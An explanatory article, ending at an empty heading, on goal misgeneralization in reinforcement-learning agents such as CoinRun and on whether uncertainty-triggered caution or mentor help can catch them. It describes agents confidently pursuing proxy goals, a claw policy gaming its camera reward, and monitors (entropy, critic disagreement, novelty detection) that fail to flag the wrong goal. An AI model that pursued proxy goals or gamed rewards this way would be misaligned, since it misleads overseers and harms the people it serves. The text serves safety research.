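# Can caution triggered by uncertainty stop an AI agent that confidently pursues the wrong goal?

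## Goal misgeneralization and the idea of acting cautiously when uncertain

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained AI system, in a new situation, keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a goal that its designers did not intend. Many AI safety proposals rely on a system stopping, asking for help or acting conservatively whenever it is uncertain. This precaution can prevent goal misgeneralization only if the system is uncertain when the failure occurs, and a system may pursue the wrong goal without showing any uncertainty.

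### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The player's character starts at the far left of a level, with a single coin at the far right and obstacles in between. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a later version in which the obstacles are saws, enemies that pace back and forth, and chasms. Touching an obstacle kills the character. The coin is the only source of reward, and a level ends when the character dies, takes the coin or runs out of time. A program generates each level from a number, so the supply of new levels is practically unlimited.

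The agent plays the game using a policy, a rule for turning observations into actions. Here the policy is a neural network that takes in the image on the screen and outputs a probability for each possible action, such as running right or jumping. The agent picks its next action at random according to those probabilities. Reinforcement learning trains the network by trial and error. The policy plays for millions of time steps, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more probable. The network stays fixed after training.

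In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on the usual layout, with the coin always at the right end next to a wall and worth a reward of 10. They then tested it on levels where the coin was at a random reachable place. This kind of difference between the situations an agent meets in training and in use is called a distribution shift. The agent generally ran past the coin to the right end.

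In CoinRun, the intended goal was to get the coin, but the agent's behaviour fits a proxy goal, "go right", which requires the same moves on every training level and different ones when the coin lies elsewhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one. It is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible intended score by more than a constant $C$. A distribution shift is an increase in the share of distinguishing levels, from $\alpha$ in training to $\beta$ in use. If scores run from 0 to 1, a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere loses at most $\alpha$ in training. In CoinRun $\alpha$ is zero, so the policy loses nothing. If one level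 in a hundred is distinguishing, it loses at most 0.01, and ordinary training, which is never run to perfection, may well leave that loss in place.

Perfect feedback does not remove the ambiguity. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an agent that learns to judge computer code from labels that are always correct. The agent may learn to predict whether code is correct, or to predict what the human engineer would say about it. Both are optimal in training, but they give different answers on code that fools the engineer.

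### Two neighbouring failures

A CoinRun agent that falls into a chasm or gets stuck has suffered a capability failure, meaning that it acts incompetently in the new situation. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) produced both a capability failure and goal misgeneralization in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it steered around the obstacles and followed that partner into one penalty after another. Its competence at following took its score well below zero, whereas standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1.

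Neither failure requires a mistake in the reward, though mistaken rewards are common too. In an example from *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022), people tried to train a policy to grab a ball with a claw by rewarding what looked like a grasp on camera. The policy learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp. Langosco and colleagues distinguish exploiting a bad reward from misgeneralizing by how the policy scores on the reward that trained it, which is high in the first case and low in the second.

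Outside games, it can be hard to tell goal misgeneralization from faulty feedback. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model that gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. Perhaps its training contained few harmful requests, and it learned a goal of being informative because that fitted the rest. But the people who rated its answers were told to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so the feedback itself may have favoured the harmful answer.

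The word "goal" need not imply that the network wants anything. Shah and colleagues require only that the system competently perform some other task in the new setting and have the skills for the intended one. There is some evidence that describing agents in terms of goals is useful. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach particular coloured shapes in mazes, then tested them on pairs of objects they had not encountered together. They fitted one score per object, separately for each agent. For about 90% of the pairs left out of the fit, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often, although nothing in training had required such consistency.

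### Trigger signal, threshold, fallback

The safeguard has three parts. The trigger signal is a quantity that a program can measure while the agent runs, such as the probability of the policy's most likely action. The threshold is the value at which the signal counts as alarming. The fallback is what the agent does once the signal crosses the threshold.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) built such a safeguard for CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They recorded the signal at every step on training levels and used percentiles of the recorded values as thresholds. With a threshold at the 20th percentile, the agent asks for help whenever its top probability is as low as it was in the lowest fifth of training steps. A mentor, which can be a person or a trusted policy, then chooses the action. In this experiment, the mentor was a second policy that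 had trained with the coin in random places. Asking takes the mentor's time and effort, and how much that matters depends on the application. Trinh and colleagues therefore did not assign a numerical penalty to asking and compared methods that asked equally often.

Fallbacks come in four main forms. A system can abstain, as a parking meter does when it returns a coin it cannot recognise. It can ask for clarification, as a voice assistant does when it finds two Annas in the address book and asks which one to call. It can hand over control, as a car's steering assistant does when it can no longer detect the lane markings. Or it can act conservatively, like a driver who slows down in fog. *Physical AI* (2026) lists much the same fallbacks for robots: reducing speed, requesting more observations and transferring control to an operator. Which one is suitable depends on the circumstances. Stopping,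 for example, is not a safe default for a car in the fast lane. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) includes reversibility, permissions and the availability of a human among the factors that a software agent's rules for switching must take into account.

Shah and colleagues list this type of safeguard among the possible remedies for goal misgeneralization. The system would keep all the functions that fit the training data and defer to humans when those functions give different outputs.

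### What an agent can be uncertain about

"Uncertain" has at least two meanings in machine learning. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) contrasts a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may give each answer a probability of one half in both cases. Uncertainty about the flip is aleatoric because it comes from chance in the process itself, while uncertainty about the word is epistemic because it comes from a lack of knowledge and can be resolved by checking a dictionary.

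The distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty is less clear than the example suggests. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the full physical state of a tossed coin could predict the result better than chance, so the classification depends on the model one uses. *Position* (2025), a critique of uncertainty measures for language-model agents, concludes that nobody can separate the two exactly in practice.

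For goal misgeneralization a different qualification matters more. The usual definition adds that more data can reduce epistemic uncertainty. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this depends on where the data come from. Young's construction is abstract, but CoinRun has the same structure. Take two hypotheses, that the reward is for the coin and that it is for reaching the right end, and give each a probability of one half. Every training level is exactly as probable under one as under the other, so each level multiplies the odds by 1:

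$$\frac{P(\text{coin} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{right end} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{1/2}{1/2} \times 1 \times 1 \times \dots \times 1 = 1$$

A million more training levels of the same kind would not change the odds between the possible goals, but a single level with the coin in the middle and the reward visible would show which one is correct. This uncertainty, however, is in the training evidence. A trained policy is one network with one way of playing, and its action probabilities need not reflect that another goal would have fit the evidence equally well.

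An agent can be uncertain about quite different things:

- which action to take: whether to jump now or keep running;
- whether the input is familiar: whether this screen resembles those in training;
- how the world works: whether a jump from here clears the chasm;
- what the goal is: whether the coin or the right end counts.

An agent can be sure of one of these and unsure of another. An agent that has no idea whether its goal is the coin or the right end of the level could still be sure of every move on the training levels, because the same moves achieve both goals. An even split between two actions may mean only that both are equally good. A level with a strange background is unfamiliar, but the best move in it may be obvious.

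The difference between knowing the world and knowing the goal is clearest in an agent that plans. Ngo and colleagues consider one with two learned models, one that predicts what each action will lead to and one that predicts how much reward each outcome brings. Improving the first model would probably make capability failures rarer. But if the reward model is systematically biased, improving the first model can also make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal. Such an agent could have excellent reasons to trust its predictions about the world but no good reason to trust its reward model.

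### When a trigger protects

A trigger signal protects against a proxy goal only if it meets three conditions:

1. It fires in distinguishing situations, those in which pursuing the proxy goal does badly by the intended one.
2. It fires before the harm.
3. It fires more often in distinguishing situations than elsewhere.

For caution to help, the agent must ask for help in time. In CoinRun, that means before the character passes the coin, but in the trials of Trinh and colleagues, most requests driven by action probabilities came at the far wall, after the mistake. For agents built on language models, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that over a long task, even a small gap between the intended and the learned objective can affect many later actions before anyone detects it.

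The comparison with other situations matters because a trigger that always fires would meet the first two conditions perfectly. It would also leave the mentor to do all the work. Suppose that a share $\beta$ of situations is distinguishing, and that the trigger fires in a fraction $s$ of those and a fraction $f$ of the rest. The share of alarms that fall in distinguishing situations is

$$\frac{\beta s}{\beta s + (1-\beta) f}$$

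If $s$ equals $f$, this equals $\beta$, and asking at random would do as well. Even a good signal can produce mostly false alarms when distinguishing situations are rare. With $\beta$ at 1%, $s$ at 90% and $f$ at 10%, about one alarm in twelve is real. A mentor who receives so many needless requests may not look closely at the real ones.

In a distinguishing situation there are four possibilities:

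| | Agent pursues the intended goal | Agent pursues a proxy goal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is uncertain | Fallback costs time but does little harm | Fallback can prevent the damage |
| Agent is confident | Agent acts, and acts well | Agent acts, and no alarm precedes the damage: the hard case |

The safeguard suits the agent that has a proxy goal and is uncertain, but even then it matters what the agent is uncertain about. If a CoinRun agent hesitates because it cannot judge a jump, a mentor who takes over the controls may steer it to the coin, but one who only explains how to clear the chasm helps it reach the wrong place.

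In the hard case, a stricter threshold helps only if the uncertainty signal changes when the two goals call for different actions. If the policy gives "run right" a probability of 99% beside the coin, as it does on open ground, then a threshold strict enough to stop it beside the coin will stop it nearly everywhere.

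## Why an agent with the wrong goal can be sure of its actions

Reinforcement learning makes a policy more certain of the actions that earned reward in training. If the proxy goal and the intended goal required the same actions in training, the policy can finish almost certain of its actions without having encountered a situation where the goals require different ones. Most of the evidence for this comes from agents that play small games, and it shows directly that these agents are competent but only indirectly that they are confident.

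### Competent pursuit of a proxy goal

Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels. An agent that trains on few levels tends to memorize sequences of moves, whereas this much variety teaches it to handle obstacles in general. But the coin was at the right end of every level. For comparison, their slides on the same work show a capability failure, which they produced by changing the contrast of the agent's input images.

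An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so the researchers estimated how often an agent that could not see the coin would collect it. Their agent did slightly better than that, which suggests the coin influenced it a little. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found almost no influence, because their agent scored nearly the same when the coin was invisible.

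Small changes to the training levels made the CoinRun agent more likely to collect the coin. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often in the test. In Shah and colleagues' version, training with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to collect coins everywhere. These results fit Abdel Sadek and colleagues' view that goal misgeneralization is a particular risk when the share of training levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one is very close to zero.

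A little variety in training is not always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent, drawn as a mouse, to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner during training, so that going to the corner no longer always reached the cheese. The agent still relied on location until the region was quite large.

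Another of their maze experiments bears more directly on uncertainty. In training, the reward was a yellow diagonal line at a random place. Each test maze held a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent had to choose between colour and shape. A person who had seen only the training mazes could not have said which object was right, because nothing in training favoured either. The agent still went for the yellow gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem).

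The proxy doesn't have to match the intended goal perfectly in training. In Langosco and colleagues' "Keys and Chests" game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce. Test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent nevertheless went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, delaying its reward. It occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

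Sometimes the agent's own success creates the new situation. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it, and it could also collect shields for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, with monsters present for nearly all of them. In 200-step tests, the agent destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. It still collected some apples, so its goal lay somewhere between the intended one and collecting only shields. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which were long enough to include time without monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200.

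The broadest evidence comes from Brown and Young, who tested 108 agents, each with a different training history. Twelve had only learned to reach one coloured shape, while the other 96 had also gone through a second stage of training. Every agent faced 276 pairs of objects, for 100 episodes per pair, and some of the objects had a colour or shape that no agent had trained on. Goals from the first stage often survived the second. For example, an agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. In these mazes, shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent had followed colour.

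Two features of Brown and Young's results count against a simple picture of single-minded agents. First, agents showed little pursuit of most objects, and in some episodes they reached neither of the two available. Second, preferences were graded, so an agent might reach one object in 60 episodes out of 100 and the other in 40. That split could reflect hesitation, or only that one object was closer in some mazes and the other in the rest. Counts of outcomes cannot distinguish these explanations. Each training history also produced just one agent, so chance may have shaped individual cases.

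### A test for goal-directedness

We can invent a goal for almost anything that moves, so we need a criterion for claiming that these agents pursue one. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes comparing two explanations of a system's behaviour: that it is a "device" following a fixed rule from inputs to outputs, or an "agent" taking the actions that best serve some goal. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because the goal of reaching the ground would not explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat when it is cold" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

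The test applies Bayes' rule to the observed path $\tau$, giving the two explanations equal prior probability:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}$$

Here $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ is the probability that an agent takes the path $\tau$, averaged over a list of possible goals. The agent is nearly rational, meaning it takes a best action for its goal with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other action with probability $\varepsilon$. The calculation also averages over all values of $\varepsilon$. $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ is a similar average over fixed rules, such as "turn left when facing a wall".

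Langosco and colleagues based their formal definition of goal misgeneralization on this test. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little of the intended reward in the new environment while $p_{\text{agt}}$ exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average. They tried the definition on four kinds of path through a 20-by-20 grid. In the table, a smaller number in the two middle columns means the explanation makes the path more probable.

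| Kind of path | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training situation: shortest path to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization: shortest path to the usual place, with the goal elsewhere | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure: random moves, unless the path crosses a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
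| Robust policy: shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test separates the misgeneralizing policy from the incapable one, as the definition requires. But simple scripts generated these paths, so the table supports the definition and does not show how trained networks behave. Also, the 0.9999 is an observer's confidence that the path has a goal, not the policy's confidence in its moves.

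For a safeguard, it matters more that the misgeneralizing policy and the robust one get the same score. A monitor that checked for goal-directed behaviour would flag an agent that moves aimlessly but miss one that heads straight for the wrong square. The calculation is also hard to scale. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small gridworlds, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it quickly becomes intractable in complex environments. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a different measure that may work with large neural networks, but it also measures how strongly a system pursues a goal without establishing which goal that is.

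### Penalties that do not change the agent's course

In the cases so far, the agent could not find out during the test that it was wrong. Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting agent could, because its inputs included the reward it had just received, which it earned only for its own visits. The agent came from another research project, and nobody had designed it to misgeneralize. In training, its expert partner could disappear partway through an episode, so the agent also learned to remember the order of the visits.

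When the researchers paired the agent with the misleading partner, which they call an "anti-expert", the agent kept following it. They had hoped the agent would follow at first, then register the penalty and start exploring.

The agent probably kept following its partner because doing so had always earned reward in training, so the network had never learned to abandon a partner after a penalty. The penalty is strong evidence about the goal, but it changes a policy's behaviour only if the network has learned to respond to it. Similarly, any trigger signal computed from the policy's action probabilities rises after a penalty only if the penalty changes those probabilities, and the agent's path suggests that it changed them little. A separate program that counted penalties could have stopped the agent after the first wrong sphere, but a running score is seldom available outside games.

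### From competence to confidence

These experiments report where the agents went, but not the probabilities the policies assigned to their actions, except in a language-model example in Shah and colleagues' paper. Calling the agents "confident" is therefore partly an inference.

An agent's competence suggests, to some extent, that it is sure of its actions. Suppose a CoinRun level contains 20 steps at which any wrong move is fatal. The agent samples each move from its policy's probabilities, so one that gives the right move a probability of 0.8 each time survives about 1% of such levels ($0.8^{20} \approx 0.012$), and one that gives it 0.97 survives about 54%. An agent that finishes reliably must therefore be close to certain at the dangerous steps. On open ground, where a wasted move does almost no harm, it could be quite unsure and still look competent, and a misplaced coin may well lie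 on open ground. Trinh and colleagues later measured the action probabilities of CoinRun agents.

The training method gives a second reason to expect confidence. Langosco and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization, as did Brown and Young. This algorithm is a policy gradient method. Such methods compute an "advantage" for each action the agent took, which is how much better the outcome was than expected. They then make actions with a positive advantage more probable and actions with a negative one less probable.

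Take a single decision in which moving right earns 1 and the alternative earns 0, and let $p$ be the probability of moving right. The expected reward is $p$, so the advantage of moving right is $1-p$ and that of the alternative is $-p$. The difference is always 1. In a simple version of the method, called the natural policy gradient, each update with step size $\eta$ therefore raises the log-odds of moving right by the same amount:

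$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \;\leftarrow\; \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \eta$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, it takes about 31 updates to go from $p = 0.6$ to $p = 0.97$, and further updates push $p$ still closer to 1. The calculation doesn't depend on why moving right was rewarded. Training levels contain no misplaced coins, so a policy that would hesitate beside one gets exactly the same training reward as a policy that would run straight past it, and training doesn't favor the hesitant policy.

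A training step can make a policy more or less certain of its actions. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that rewarding an action that is already likely concentrates the probabilities, while rewarding an unlikely one spreads them out. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes the same pattern in language models. Late in training, likely actions usually earn the reward, so the probabilities tend to become more concentrated. The theory expresses this effect as a covariance between an action's log-probability and its advantage. However, *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak correlations between that covariance and measured changes in concentration, perhaps because the theory assumes a simpler optimizer than the ones people use.

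Measurements on language-model agents mostly show, as expected, that training makes them more certain of their actions. The usual measure is action entropy, which is zero when one action has all the probability and highest when all actions are equally likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. *ENVS* (2026) measured the entropy of agents that operate graphical interfaces in 54 states held out from training. Entropy was lower after policy gradient training than in the original model, which shows that the added certainty was not confined to the states used in training. It was higher than in the original model after a form of supervised training.

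Designers often add a small reward for entropy to keep a policy exploring. Langosco et al. and Brown and Young both gave it a weight of 0.01. In the two-action example, this bonus stops the log-odds from rising once they equal the difference in reward divided by the weight. A reward difference of 0.035 therefore gives log-odds of $0.035/0.01 = 3.5$, or a probability of about 0.97. The bonus applies to the situations that occur in training and does not depend on what the goal is, so it does not specifically make a policy less certain where two goals favor different actions.

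A system can also be sure of a wrong choice without any neural network or reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues describe a flight-booking assistant that learns from two of a user's past choices. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it is at night. The user's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, and stops most of all. The assistant happens to find the weights 1, −5 and 2, which reproduce both past choices but favour expensive night flights.

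Suppose the user must next choose between two non-stop flights, one by day that costs 4 and one at night that costs 9. Her own weights give them scores of −4 and −12. The assistant's weights give them 4 and 11, so it books the night flight by a margin of 7 points. Its margins over the runner-up were 6 and 8 in the two choices it learned from. The margin is a natural measure of confidence, so the assistant appears about as confident as before, even though it books the flight that is worse for her.

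### The same entropy at the wall and beside the coin

The same comparison is possible for action probabilities in CoinRun. Suppose that a policy chooses among four moves: right, jump, left and stay. At the usual end of a level, with the coin next to the wall, it gives "right" a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. Its action entropy is

$$H = -0.97\log_2 0.97 - 3 \times 0.01\log_2 0.01 \approx 0.043 + 0.199 = 0.242 \text{ bits}$$

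The maximum entropy for four moves is 2 bits. Now suppose the coin sits on a ledge in the middle of a level, directly above the character, who must jump to take it. If the coin has no influence on the policy, "right" still gets a probability of 0.97 and the other moves 0.01 each. The entropy is again 0.242 bits, so no entropy threshold can distinguish the two places.

A policy that gave weight to both goals would be uncertain where they call for different actions. One example is the average of this policy and an equally decisive one that pursues the coin. At the wall both policies choose "right", so the entropy of the average stays at 0.242 bits. Beside the ledge the second policy gives "jump" a probability of 0.97, so the average gives "right" and "jump" 0.49 each and the other two moves 0.01 each. The entropy rises to about 1.14 bits, and a threshold of half a bit would stop the agent in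 the right place. Ordinary training does not require a single policy to behave like this average.

The probabilities in this example are invented. A real network's probabilities might change somewhat when the coin is in an unusual place, even if the network had learned to go right. The example assumes that the coin makes no difference. The evidence that it makes little or none comes from the agents' behaviour and from a second part of Langosco and colleagues' network.

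### Disagreement between the policy and the critic

The network that Langosco and colleagues trained has two outputs: the actor, which is the policy, and the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic helps to calculate advantages during training but does not choose actions. If the critic had learned the value of the coin even though the policy had not, a drop in its estimate could serve as a signal to trigger caution.

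The researchers compared the critic's value estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Monitoring for a drop in estimated value would therefore not have revealed that the agent was leaving the coin behind.

In the next test, the character could pass through the wall at the end of the level. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. Every time the character reached the wall (n = 114), it went through and kept moving right. A policy pursuing what the critic valued would have kept the character at the wall or brought it back. The policy had learned something like "go right", and the critic something like "get to the wall".

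A monitor could use such a mismatch as a warning, raising an alarm whenever the policy keeps heading for states that the critic values less. This would work at the permeable wall. In an ordinary level with a misplaced coin, the monitor would probably not raise an alarm, because going right also leads to the wall, and the policy and the critic differ only beyond it. Comparing two parts of a system reveals an error only if the parts do not share it. The monitor would do better if the critic had learned the true value of the coin and only the policy had gone wrong, which Langosco and colleagues mention as another way goal misgeneralization can arise. The critic's value estimate would then fall as the character moved past the coin, and a mentor could still turn the character around.

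A signal based on mismatches between an agent's policy and its value estimates would also raise false alarms. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) examined AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The paper compared the moves that the policy output favoured with those that the value output implied, and found mismatches in simple games such as tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, even though the goal was plainly to win. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), which covers the same experiments, reports that the value estimates generalized poorly to positions that the program had rarely or never visited. Such mismatches may therefore indicate unfamiliar positions more than a wrong goal.

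A more developed version needs an agent that has a learned model of its world as well as a value function. Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, had such agents estimate the value of a situation $s$ in several ways. The agent can read the value $\hat v(s)$ off directly, or it can imagine $k$ steps ahead, add up the predicted rewards $\hat r_i$ and use the value function only for the situation $\hat s_k$ that it expects to reach:

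$$\hat v_k(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma^{\,i-1}\,\hat r_i + \gamma^k\,\hat v(\hat s_k)$$

The factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the model and the value function are both accurate, the estimates for different $k$ agree, so a large spread means the model, the value function or both are wrong. In five games from Procgen, the collection that includes CoinRun, the spread was low on training levels and higher on unseen ones. The spread on unseen levels shrank as the number of training levels grew.

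A small spread does not show that the estimates are right. Suppose the model and the value function have both learned that reaching the wall brings a reward of 10, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the character is three steps from the wall with the coin far behind it. The direct estimate is 8.1. Looking one step ahead gives $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$, and looking two or three steps ahead gives $0.81 \times 10 = 8.1$. The estimates all agree, but they are wrong because the actual reward at the wall will be zero.

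Filos and colleagues point out that training on real experience prevents a model and a value function from agreeing on wrong answers. But in CoinRun, that experience comes from training levels where the reward was at the wall, so it would confirm the shared mistake. A misplaced coin might still affect the model and the value function differently, much as the permeable wall affected the actor and the critic differently. Filos and colleagues did not test agents with misgeneralized goals, and Langosco and colleagues' agents had no learned world model, so this could not be tested on them.

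## Asking for help when the choice of action is uncertain

The spread in the policy's action probabilities is the trigger signal that takes the least extra computation, since the policy already computes those probabilities at every step. In the most direct test of this signal, Trinh and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun levels with the coin at the right end, then had it play 1,000 levels with the coin in random places. Whenever the trigger fired, the mentor chose the action for that step only.

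The coin is worth a reward of 10, so an average reward of 7 means the character got it on 70% of levels. The researchers expected that an agent in an unfamiliar situation would be unsure what to do and that its action probabilities would show this.

### Five measures of an unsure policy

The policy network first gives each action $i$ a score $z_i$, known as a logit, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

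$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Trinh and colleagues compared five triggers, which fire when

- the highest probability is below a threshold;
- the highest logit is below a threshold;
- the probability of the action the agent has just drawn is below a threshold;
- the logit of that action is below a threshold;
- the action entropy is above a threshold.

These measures can disagree. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so logits of 4, 0, 0 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 9, 5, 5 and 5. But a threshold of 6 on the highest logit stops the agent in the first case and not in the second. Entropy also depends on how the policy divides the remaining probability among the other actions. A policy that splits its probability evenly between two moves has an entropy of 1 bit. One that gives one move a probability of one half and divides the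 rest equally among three others has an entropy of about 1.79 bits, although its highest probability is the same.

The two measures based on the drawn action depend partly on luck. If the policy gives "right" a probability of 0.97, the agent draws another move 3% of the time, and only then are the measures low. This is nearly backwards when the agent is beside a misplaced coin, because it mistakenly runs right without asking for help, but asks when it draws the rare jump that might have hit the coin.

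For each threshold, the researchers plotted average reward against the ask-for-help percentage, which is the share of time steps on which the agent asks for help. Every signal gives the same result at 0%, where the agent plays alone, and at 100%, where the mentor plays alone, so a better signal can raise the curve only between those two ends.

When the threshold was set at a given percentile of the training values, the agent asked for help on almost exactly that percentage of steps in the test levels. At the 20th percentile, for example, it asked on about 20% of steps. The agent was therefore about as sure of its moves on levels it was failing as on levels it had mastered. This is more direct evidence of its confidence than its route is. The agent could still have been briefly uncertain beside the coin, because a few steps would hardly change the overall percentage.

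### Requests at the far wall

The agent earned more reward with any of the five triggers than with no help, even when it asked very rarely, and the triggers did not differ significantly from one another.

The agent without help already collects many coins by accident, so the triggers had less room to improve its results. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the same kind of training got the randomly placed coin on 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent used to measure how many coins an agent picks up in passing. Some of the remaining failures may also be deaths at obstacles. A mentor who takes over for a difficult jump prevents those deaths without correcting the agent's goal, and average reward doesn't distinguish that benefit from the benefit of correcting the goal.

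But most of the requests came too late, at the far wall. Trinh and colleagues found that the agent rarely asked for help when it reached the coin in the middle of the level, which was the only difference from the training levels. So its uncertainty rarely, if ever, spiked beside the coin.

They suggest that at the wall the agent realizes there is no coin and that the level isn't ending as it should. A simpler explanation is that being at the wall with the level still running is new to the policy, whether or not the network detects that the coin is missing. In training, the coin was next to the wall and touching the coin ended the level, so this situation never occurred. This explanation also fits better with the researchers' later conclusion that the network has no representation of the coin, since such a network could hardly detect the coin's absence.

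Help at the wall can still be useful in CoinRun, because the character can walk back. But the mentor chooses only one action per request, so it may move the character a step to the left, and the agent may then run right again unless it asks for more help. Returning to a coin halfway along the level would take a long series of requests. Trinh and colleagues name longer handovers as a subject for future work. If the agent had done something irreversible on its way to the wall, even a long handover there could not undo it.

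### Asking at random

Because the action probabilities changed so late, the researchers turned to the agent's observations. They used Deep SVDD, a novelty detector that trains a network to map familiar inputs close together and then scores a new input by its distance from their centre. One version took the raw screen image as input, and the other took the agent's "latent" features, the numbers in the penultimate layer of its policy network. The version using latent features clearly outperformed the action-based triggers, while the image version barely did. The researchers suspect that the coin takes up too few pixels, compared with backgrounds, floors and monsters, for the image version to pick it out.

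They then tried a trigger that made the agent ask for help with a fixed probability at every step, regardless of what was on the screen. This random baseline significantly outperformed all five action-based triggers and did about as well as novelty detection.

The random baseline matters because a mentor who plays well will raise the reward almost whenever it takes over. Comparing a trigger with no help therefore mixes the benefit of having a mentor with the benefit of the signal. If $R(q)$ is the average reward when the agent asks on a share $q$ of steps, the two come apart like this:

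$$\underbrace{R_{\text{signal}}(q)-R_{\text{no help}}}_{\text{total gain}} = \underbrace{R_{\text{random}}(q)-R_{\text{no help}}}_{\text{gain from having a mentor}} + \underbrace{R_{\text{signal}}(q)-R_{\text{random}}(q)}_{\text{gain from the signal}}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the average reward is 6 without help, 7 with an entropy trigger and 8 with random requests at the same rate. The mentor's help adds 2 points and using entropy to choose when to ask removes 1, so the entropy trigger's net gain of 1 point comes from the mentor. In the experiment, the action-based triggers did worse than random requests at the same rate, and novelty detection did about as well as random requests.

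In its announcement of the work by Trinh and colleagues, the Center for Human-Compatible AI answers "mostly yes", with substantial weaknesses, to the question of whether asking for help when uncertain can mitigate goal misgeneralization. Asking for help does seem to mostly work, but this answer gives too much credit to uncertainty, because the agent would have done better to ask at random.

The likely reason is that random requests fall throughout the level, so some come before the character has passed the coin. Suppose the character spends ten steps within reach of the coin and asks on 20% of steps. The chance of at least one request in time is $1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$. An agent that makes the same number of requests, but makes them all at the wall, has no chance of asking in time. The novelty detector that used the agent's features also spread its requests over the whole level, and Trinh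 and colleagues found no correlation between those requests and the appearance of the coin in the middle. Its advantage over the action-based triggers therefore probably came from when it happened to ask and had little to do with detecting anything new.

Asking for help at random is a poor safeguard, though it is a useful baseline. Its success here depends on the mentor having several steps in which to correct the agent. If a single action does the damage, asking on 20% of steps prevents it only 20% of the time, and without a signal for when to ask, the agent can improve on that only by asking more often.

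### Policies trained to know when to ask

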